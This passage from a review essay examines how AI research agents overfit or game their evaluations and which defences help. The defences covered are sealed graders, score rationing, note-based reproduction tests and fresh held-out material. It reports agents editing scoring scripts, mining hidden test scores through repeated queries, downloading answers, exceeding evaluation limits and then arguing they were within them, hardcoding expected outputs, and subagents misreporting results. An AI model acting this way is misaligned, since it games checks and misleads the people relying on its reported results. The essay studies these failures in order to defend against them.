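| None | 100% | 100% |
| A clean outside copy computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| Training code cannot open held-out files | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection covers a gap in the other. A clean copy of the scoring code will still give a high score to a model that trained on the test answers, and blocking access to the test files doesn't stop an agent from editing the scoring script to print a better number.

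The zeros apply only to these attacks, and a more inventive attacker might do better. Atinafu and Cohen's file protection works inside the running program, and they warn that its log can miss files opened by a separate process that the program starts. It is safer to keep the protected files in a separate container, where the agent's code can't open them.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with no attack script, telling them only to improve the metric. These agents changed the evaluation in about half of their runs and never tried to read the held-out files. Two agent designs supplied equal numbers of runs, so a rate of one half for both models may mean that one design nearly always tampered and the other almost never did. Both models were small and old (TinyLlama and an early Qwen), so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. Blocking only the held-out files would have been the wrong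 choice here, because the agents tampered with the evaluation instead.

With these unscripted agents, protecting the scoring added roughly 25 to 31% to the typical running time. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this to extra checks and to the agents triggering more evaluations. When an agent made no changes, full protection added only about 2%. On tasks where training takes hours, the checks themselves should be a small part of the running time.

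### What sealing leaves open

A sealed evaluator can return much more than a score. When people who want agents to see their criteria complain that a bare score tells an agent too little, they are objecting to AIRA2's thin feedback more than to sealing. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the grading service runs in its own container and the agent has no access to the outside network. When the agent requests validation, it gets the score and a full record of what its system did on each validation task, so it can study its failures closely without access to the grader or the test. At the end it submits one candidate, which the service runs once on the test tasks, with no feedback to the agent.

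A locked container doesn't protect the answers if the agent can also find them elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks in a second benchmark, but a manual audit found that only six of those wins were clean. In one of the others, the agent had downloaded the answers from the web.

An agent can also learn from a sealed test set by requesting scores repeatedly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 that had trained legitimate classifiers on three data sets of network traffic. To set the threshold at which each classifier raises an alarm, the agent wrote a script that sent candidate thresholds to the evaluation service one at a time and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test. It called the service 128 times and settled on extreme values such as 0.99992. The benchmark's judge marked the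 result as valid, although most of the reported lead over earlier work came from this tuning. The agent could do this without seeing a label or changing the scoring code because the service returned a test score for every request.

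## The case for rationing what each score reveals

That service's operators could have stopped the agent from tuning against the hidden test by telling it less each time it asked. Advocates of rationing scores this way can calculate how much overfitting a given ration allows.

A score on 500 yes-or-no questions can take 501 values, so it carries up to nine bits of information about an answer key that holds only 500 bits. An agent can learn the answer to any one question just by changing its response and resubmitting, because the score will rise or fall by 0.2 percentage points.

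Fewer bits mean less overfitting because they leave the agent fewer places to end up. Suppose all the feedback in a run adds up to $k$ bits. The run can then go at most $2^k$ ways, and once the training data and random seeds are fixed, the agent can finish with at most $2^k$ different models. Someone could in principle list these models before the agent saw a single score. Each model on the list is a candidate fixed in advance, so ordinary statistics apply to it. With $n$ development items, the chance that any score on the list is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

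$$2^k \times 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 5,000 items and no feedback, the chance of an error above four points is less than one in four million. After ten bits of feedback it is at most about one in 4,300, and after twenty bits at most about one in four. These limits hold however the agent uses the bits, even if it is trying to cheat.

### The reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem. A year later, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the theory into a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst, who could be a person or an agent, uses the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the procedure. Someone sets a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget of corrections. For each query:

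1. Thresholdout computes the quantity the analyst asked about, such as a classifier's accuracy, on both the training and the held-out data.
2. If the two values differ by less than the threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst could have computed that alone, and so learns just one bit: the model has not overfitted.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added, and takes one off the budget.
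4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. The noise comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that no single record has much influence on them. The number of questions the analyst can ask is exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on data with no signal. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label pointed the same way in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out data, though its true accuracy could be no better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer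 overfitted, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points. When 20 attributes did carry a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover these results.

A research agent that trains neural networks would use up the budget, because these networks often get nearly all their training examples right and the two values would differ widely on almost every query. The agent could set aside some training examples and submit its score on those instead, since the proof works with an estimate from any source.

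Dwork and colleagues also describe a stricter procedure, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits both the number of questions and the number of failed checks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) likewise releases only yes-or-no answers. Under its method, a scientist looks for hypotheses in a separate exploration set and uses the held-out data only to confirm them.

### The Ladder

Contest organisers need less than this, since a leaderboard only has to get each team's best score right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a procedure that stores each team's best score so far. When a submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the procedure shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, however far short the submission fell. With a margin of one point out of 100, a team can see only about a hundred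 improvements, however often it submits.

After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ held-out examples, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows far more slowly with $k$ than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ error that full scores allow. However, because of the cube root, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for candidates fixed in advance.

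Because the margin is awkward to choose, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. They attacked this version on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels by making random submissions and combining those that had raised the score. Under the same attack, a Kaggle-style leaderboard soon showed a large improvement that did not exist, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce.

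They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. The replay shows that the Ladder did no harm in that contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because there had been little overfitting.

Blum and Hardt think the Ladder may explain why people can often reuse a test set without much damage. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether the latest attempt clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Karpathy's loop is similar, but it requires no minimum margin of improvement and shows the agent the full score.

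Teams of agents weaken the guarantee. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Nine agents that share their findings are much like one participant with nine accounts, so the Ladder would need about nine times as much data. Giving the team one Ladder, with one record of the best score, would avoid this increase.

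### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues cut the feedback further. Their version tells the agent whether a model improved on the best so far, and nothing else. Before the run they fix the number of queries, $T$, and the number of improvements after which it stops. The score of the model that makes the $j$-th improvement is then within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

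of its true value. $N_j$ counts the possible histories that end in a $j$-th improvement, and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of error at that step. Both numbers in the binomial are reduced by one because the first model always counts as an improvement.

With 5,000 development items, 50 queries, seven improvements and a total error chance of 5% shared equally among the seven, the first model has one possible history and a bound of about 2.4 points. The seventh has about 14 million possible histories, but its bound is only 4.7 points because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number.

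The same reasoning shows how much each part of the ration tightens the bound. Without the limit on improvements, 50 one-bit answers would give a bound of around six points. Fifty full scores, each with 5,001 possible values, would give a bound of around 20 points, too wide to be much use. The actual error is usually far smaller than these bounds.

The bound depends heavily on the amount of data. With the 36 development problems that Jin and colleagues had for their command-line task, it would start at 28 points for the first model, so rationing can't make a development set that small trustworthy.

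Bertran and colleagues then tried one-bit feedback on eight tasks. The agents, all running Claude Opus, predicted incomes from census data, classified synthetic gene profiles, judged the sentiment of film reviews and classified images in two data sets. They also trained an image generator, a language model and a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The comparison used three runs of each kind of agent.

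Their explanation is that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up as a simple "improved" or "not improved". The agents also had the labelled training data and could watch their own training runs, so they had much more information than the one bit. An agent with only that bit would probably have struggled to diagnose something like Athanor's looping answers.

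On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound put the true accuracy within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the score. Development and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. In several cases the ranges for early and late models didn't overlap, so the agent had made real progress, allowing for the 5% chance of error.

But the agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either. Their development and held-out scores rose together on all eight tasks, partly because the development sets had at least 5,000 items. The experiment therefore shows that rationing did little harm, but it can't show that rationing prevents overfitting, because there was almost none even without it.

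### Can another agent repeat the result from a short note?

An agent that has found a good general method should be able to explain it in a short note, but if it has instead learned the quirks of 5,000 particular items, they won't fit. Bertran and colleagues used this difference to test whether a result is real.

One agent searched for better models using full scores. A second agent read its records and compressed the winning strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from only this note, the training data and some starter code. For the film-review task, the note named a small pre-trained language model and a few training settings. For the language-model task, it was a string of abbreviations that only a specialist could read.

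The fresh agents came within 5% of the original development score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new best. Both note lengths gave the same results. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet, the larger image data set, and one was on CIFAR-10, the smaller. In a separate trial with the language model, a 16-token note was still enough, but an eight-token note left out the batch size and other settings, and performance fell sharply.

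The 5% margin is easy to meet on some tasks. Fresh agents with no note reached 91.1% on the film reviews, within 5% of the best models' roughly 94%. A better argument is that blank notes did not come close to the later models' performance on any of the six tasks where the researchers tried them, while the short notes mostly did.

The researchers then tried to produce overfitting. They gave agents the development examples with their labels and told them their only objective was to maximise the development score. On some tasks they also shrank the development set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, and made some labels wrong. The agents trained on the development data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the development score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

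Fresh agents with notes of up to 128 tokens scored more than 5% below the development score at all 38 and at six of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

| | Fresh agent fell short | Fresh agent matched |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

This is a good way to detect agents that have trained on the answers. The experiment provides less evidence about adaptive overfitting, because these agents didn't need to learn anything from scores. Some tuning would also fit easily into a note. For example, a fresh agent could copy the alarm thresholds that the GLM-5.2 agent tuned on its hidden test.

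Both experiments assume that the agent knows nothing about the development data except what the researchers reveal. But a language model may have memorised parts of a public data set before the experiment began. Bertran and colleagues banned pre-trained models on ImageNet for a related reason. As evidence against memorisation, they point out that their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They accept that this doesn't rule it out, and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

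### Totals for all the data, details only for training

In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improves the software around another AI agent. Its access to results falls between seeing every marked answer and receiving one bit. The coding agent may see total scores on any of the data, but individual questions, answers and records of what went wrong only for the training items. It can therefore diagnose failures in detail on items that nobody will use to judge the result. VeRO also limits the number of evaluations, usually to eight.

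The effect of that limit varied by task. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools, the average held-out score rose from 0.119 with two evaluations to 0.195 with eight, then fell to 0.170 with 32. On a simulated retail help desk, the average kept rising, from 0.412 with two to 0.528 with 32, so a limit of eight would have lowered the agent's score. On science questions and mathematics, the number of evaluations made almost no difference. Each average comes from three runs, so the drop on GAIA may be noise.

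To see whether they needed to enforce the rule, Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code the instructions without the restrictions that enforced them. An AI judge read its 258 messages and flagged ten violations. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the agent printed a test question with its answer to check the structure of the data set. Later it counted nine training evaluations against its limit of eight, and argued that it was within the limit if one repeat counted as "shared". This single run had fewer than ten separate violations, because six of the flags concern the same overrun, which the agent kept mentioning, and two concern one command and its output.

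Even an agent that obeys the rule can misuse the test set. After one version scored 62% on the 100 test questions, the agent decided to run a second version on them to see whether it did better. The judge's rules allowed this because the agent would see only a total. But a score near 62% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, and an agent that keeps the best of several versions is using the test set as development data.

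### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' main task was to train a model to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

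The score was the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained with its help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

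Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, working in separate sandboxes but sharing findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The comparison slightly favours the agents, since they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones.

Wen and colleagues had removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes, for the training data as well as the test data. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score, as often as they liked. They still found ways to exploit it:

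- They trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- They picked the five test questions they were least sure of, tried both answers to each while leaving everything else unchanged, and kept whichever scored higher.

On the two other tasks, maths and coding, the agents exploited the data. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs that came from the same AI model and worked out which groups were more often right. Rationing scores would do little to stop these tricks, because they depend on patterns in the questions.

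Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks.

This doesn't show that rationing what each score reveals would fail, because Wen and colleagues describe limits on the number of scores but not on their precision. Limiting submissions leaves each score as informative as before. Ten full scores on 5,000 questions could carry over 120 bits, while fifty answers under the one-bit procedure, with seven improvements, carry about 24.

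This behaviour is probably more common with some agents and tasks than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes 4,800 runs in which agents could check their work against the test labels through a scoring tool. Most called it rarely, and only 4.4% of runs looked like attempts to use repeated scores to get closer to the answers. Most of the flagged runs were on one task, estimating the redshift of galaxies, where an agent called the tool up to 111 times. The criterion for flagging a run was repeated checks after file edits with no code run in between, so it would tend to miss an agent that retrained its model with a new seed each time.

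### How much of the 0.97 was real

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is a development score. They had no untouched set of chat questions to check it against. Picking lucky seeds probably inflated the score somewhat. With a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, two points of luck would add 0.1 to PGR, which could explain part of the rise from 0.23, but hardly all. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

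The researchers also tested the two best methods on maths and coding, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice what people had achieved. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. Luck on the chat questions alone would not have produced these results, so at least the best method was a real advance.

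It is less clear that the methods are useful in practice. When Anthropic tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls the method it tried the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If the full report is right, the trial didn't directly test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the larger model, and that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

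### Why the agents behaved differently

Bertran and colleagues found almost no overfitting even with full scores, while Anthropic's agents mined their scores for answers. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | One-bit study | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the training data | Yes | No |
| Inputs used for scoring | Kept out of the workspace | In the sandbox |
| What the agent submitted | A trained model or a file of predictions | Predictions |
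| What came back | A full score, or one bit | A full score |
| Limit | 50 queries and 7 improvements with one-bit feedback | None in the main experiment |
| Agents | One per run | Nine, sharing findings |

Access to the inputs is a good explanation for how agents inferred the labels. An agent can try both answers to a question it is unsure about only if it knows which question it is answering. An agent that submits a trained model without seeing the items the model will be tested on can't easily change one answer without changing others. Having the inputs also made it easier for Anthropic's agents to run the programs they were supposed to judge, or to sort them by author.

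Access to the questions doesn't explain the lucky seeds, since an agent can pick those without seeing a single question. One-bit feedback wouldn't stop this. If an agent submitted 50 equally good models that differed only in their seeds, four or five would count as improvements on average, which is within the limit of seven. The limit and the size of the development set keep the damage small. With 5,000 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the luckiest of the 50 models would score only about 1.5 points above its true accuracy. Some of Bertran and colleagues' agents may have done this without producing a noticeable gap.

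The missing training labels may matter as much as the inputs. The agents in the one-bit study could set aside some labelled training examples and test their ideas on those as often as they wished. Anthropic's agents had no correct labels, because the problem was to do without them, so the remote score was their only measure of whether anything worked. That gave them far more reason to get as much as they could out of each submission.

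Anthropic could withhold the inputs from the agents without changing the problem by having its server run each finished model on questions the agents had never seen. That should stop agents from guessing labels one at a time. If the server also reported only improvements above a fixed margin, such guesses would be useless even to agents that had the inputs. With a margin of one percentage point on 5,000 questions, an agent would have to correct more than 50 answers at once to learn anything.

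## The case for judging the result on fresh material afterwards

Even if the server had leaked nothing, Anthropic could have learned from its scores only how well a method works on questions like those the agents had practised on. Sealing and rationing make a score a better guide to new items from the same source, but can't show whether the method works anywhere else. People who favour judging the work afterwards want to test the finished method with data, tasks or judges that played no part in producing it. Wen and colleagues similarly advise testing agents' methods on new data sets.

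### Shortcuts that survive a random split

Suppose a company wants to predict how much power its machines will use, and has twenty records from each of 500 machines. It holds out a fifth of the records at random. Nearly every machine then has records in both parts, so a model can score well by recognising a machine and repeating its past average. That method won't work for a new machine, which has no past records.

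Hiding the held-out labels and returning only one bit per attempt don't prevent this, because the agent can learn the shortcut from the training data alone. The shortcut would even pass Bertran and colleagues' reproduction test, since "predict each machine's past average" fits in a 32-token note.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts of this kind in artificial data. Each agent received a training set and a public test set, split 80 to 20, and tried to get the best public score. Afterwards, the researchers scored its solution again on a hidden test set without the shortcut. In one task, every record came from a source such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was

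$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $\beta^{\top}x$ is a signal that a model can learn from the record's 50 features, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to source $e$ and unrelated to the features. Suppose the offset is typically about 1 and the noise about 0.1. A model that has learned the signal perfectly will still be off by about 1. Records from one source have nearly the same features, so a model that looks up the source's average will be off by little more than 0.1, but only for sources in its training data.

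| Task | Shortcut | Change in the hidden test | Runs judged to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a number for known sources | Look up the source's average | All sources are new | 82.5% |
| Predict a number from features alone | Copy the answer of a near-identical training record | No near-duplicates | 72.5% |
| Predict the result of a coin flip | Fit the public test labels | New coin flips | 16.3% |

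Across all three tasks and seven agents, AI judges decided that 57.1% of runs had exploited the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%, though more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. On the two tasks that involved predicting numbers, the typical exploiting solution had an error about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one. For the other solutions, the difference was about 0.01. The judges could see the hidden scores when they decided, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

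Prasad and colleagues' term "reward hacking" is harsh for some of these runs. In half of them, nobody had told the agent that the model would have to work for new users or devices. If it only had to work for existing ones, using their history would be good practice. In the other half, the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, and the rate of exploitation was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. For six of the seven agents, a further AI judge found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the exploiting runs. Whether the agent meant to cheat matters little to someone who plans to use the model, though, because the model fails on new sources either way.

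Exploitation was less common on more realistic tasks. *Chasing the Public Score* describes 1,326 runs in which 13 coding agents worked on 34 machine-learning code repositories while a user kept pressing for a higher public score. In 403 runs (30%), the agent raised the public score with a shortcut that did not improve its result on a hidden private evaluation.

Prasad and colleagues could build the right hidden test because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. The company with the machines would have to notice that its records are grouped by machine, then hold out all the records from some machines instead of single records. Data collected later or somewhere else can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected, but only if it happens to differ from the original data in a way that makes those shortcuts fail.

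### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and revealing private information. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

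Each behaviour had its own set of benchmarks. The agents tried to raise the score on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which served as development data. A held-out benchmark, which they never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over. Three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, checked whether the training had damaged the model. The agents submitted trained models to an outside evaluator and never saw a test example from any benchmark.

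The score for each hill-climbing benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages across the benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

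The table shows the best result for each behaviour on the hill-climbing benchmarks, what was new about the held-out benchmark, and the size of the larger model on which Chen and colleagues repeated the test.

| Behaviour | Gap closed | New in the held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | 4.5× |
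| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (obeying harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | An unseen type of disguise | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, other occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
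| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy (caving in to the user) | 26% | Repeated pushback over several turns | 2× |

The method with the highest hill-climbing score beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The gains also held up on the larger models. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

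These tests were not equally fresh. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on Petri and the larger models. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice, and treat Petri as the real test. They scored the larger models on the same benchmark, so the choice may have slightly inflated those results. The held-out test for power seeking was also close to an ordinary split, because it used other games from a benchmark the agents were already training for.

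The best evidence for testing on fresh material comes from runs in which the agents optimized for only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The agents would normally have optimized for two other benchmarks too, and there the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Chen and colleagues then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three new refusal tests, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

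Nobody in these runs had read a test item or altered a scorer. The methods had learned to handle one benchmark's way of posing the problem, and they may well have worked on new items from that benchmark. The theory behind rationing wouldn't have helped, since its bounds apply only to such items.

The same experiments also count against the strongest version of the view, that nothing done during the work is enough. Agents given several different benchmarks to optimize for did produce methods that worked on other benchmarks. But a designer can't tell in advance whether a set of benchmarks is varied enough, and Chen and colleagues found out only by testing the methods on those other benchmarks.

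Development scores were also a poor guide to which of two decent methods was better. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 respectively. Chen and colleagues present this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two behaviours.

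The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because it used the hill-climbing benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

The capability check was too coarse to show that the training did no harm. It used 200 prompts, and a method failed only if its score for following instructions dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A drop in every case is hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the runs started from the same model.

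### What the papers' own authors noticed

All of these tests produce a number, but much research has no obvious number to improve, and somebody has to judge whether the work answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges who had just spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to GPUs and the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

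The two questions were how to control a chatbot's persona and how to detect when the data fed to a model called TabPFN no longer resemble the data it was built for. The authors gave the agent's paper on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and its paper on TabPFN 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

Both papers would have passed a check on the agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues also thought the literature reviews were good and the first hypotheses sensible.

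The reviewers objected to the reasoning and the choice of experiments. The agent working on TabPFN had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the personas paper, the agent appeared to have hand-picked the traits it studied, and one of its measures may have been circular. Someone could rerun all the code and confirm every number without noticing these problems.

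An AI reviewer noticed much of it. The agents could ask a subagent to review their drafts, and it pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove the general claim. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones and usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdict. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't rethink the experiments. An outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that too much weight.

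The agents saw these reviews while they worked, so the reviews were feedback rather than a fresh judgement. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that the AI reviewer inside its system gave the system's papers 5.0 out of 5 for how well a reader could verify them, while two AI models that had played no part in the work gave 4.3 and 2.8. Some of the difference may be because the inside reviewer could consult the experiment records, while the outside models had only the papers.

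The authors were not neutral judges, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and those who did the grading are also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, some experts thought the system needed tighter guardrails, which might have fixed some of the problems. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, most of the same failures appeared.

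### Reading the work instead

Some evidence suggests that held-out tests add little once somebody reads the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a workspace where cheating was easy, because the agents could read and edit both the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers had secretly removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, to use afterwards. They also asked AI judges to read the final code, and people checked every solution that any method had flagged.

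Fourteen solutions from the three main agents passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, such as writing the expected answers into the program, and three used a rule of thumb that didn't work in general. The other four, more than a quarter of the total, were false alarms, because they were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

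Three of Claude Code's programs passed every test, visible and held-out, even though they used rules of thumb that were wrong in general. A program might, for instance, always answer 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right.

The AI judges did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known cheat. But people reviewed only flagged solutions, so a cheat that every method missed would not appear in the count. Gabor and colleagues also expect judging to be harder on larger programs, and note that other researchers found AI judges much less reliable there.

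EvilGenie is stronger evidence against ordinary splits than against fresh material. The held-out tests were a random part of the same test suite, so they shared its gaps. If hardly any test in the suite has a large input whose answer isn't 0, a random 30% won't have many either. New tests written to cover the whole problem might have caught those three programs, and Gabor and colleagues suggest having an AI model write such tests.

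A judge who reads code can also miss faults that a fresh test would reveal. The AI judge that reviewed the GLM-5.2 agent's network classifiers accepted alarm thresholds that the agent had tuned on the hidden test. In Chen and colleagues' system, an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before training, but a method that worked on only one jailbreak benchmark could pass because its code broke no rule.

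### How fresh material runs out

A fresh test stops being fresh once its result influences the work. Suppose a test lets a worthless method through 5% of the time. If a team tries a method, sees it fail, goes back to work and tries again, then after ten worthless methods the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Chen and colleagues used Petri as the untouched test in their main experiment. In a follow-up, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used the Petri score to guide the search. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. That 65% is a development score, so it would take another test to show how much of the improvement is real.

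One answer is to use several layers of tests. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another agent's code 99 times. The agent under revision saw only public scores on its tasks, while the rewrites to keep were chosen using private scores. The seven accepted rewrites raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Because the private scores had been used for selection, Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had never influenced the search.

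On all four evaluations, the final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. An earlier version did better than the final agent on two of them, so the agent with the highest private grade was not the best on every evaluation. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% over the search, although agents were not selected for this.

Each extra layer needs unused material, and expert judgement is the scarcest kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because a careful review takes experts days. One of those papers has since been published, so an agent with web access could now look up the findings.

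Experts can save time by writing down their standards beforehand and leaving the marking to an AI judge. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents, which were told all the conditions, wrote 135 papers, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, marked them in about 63 hours.

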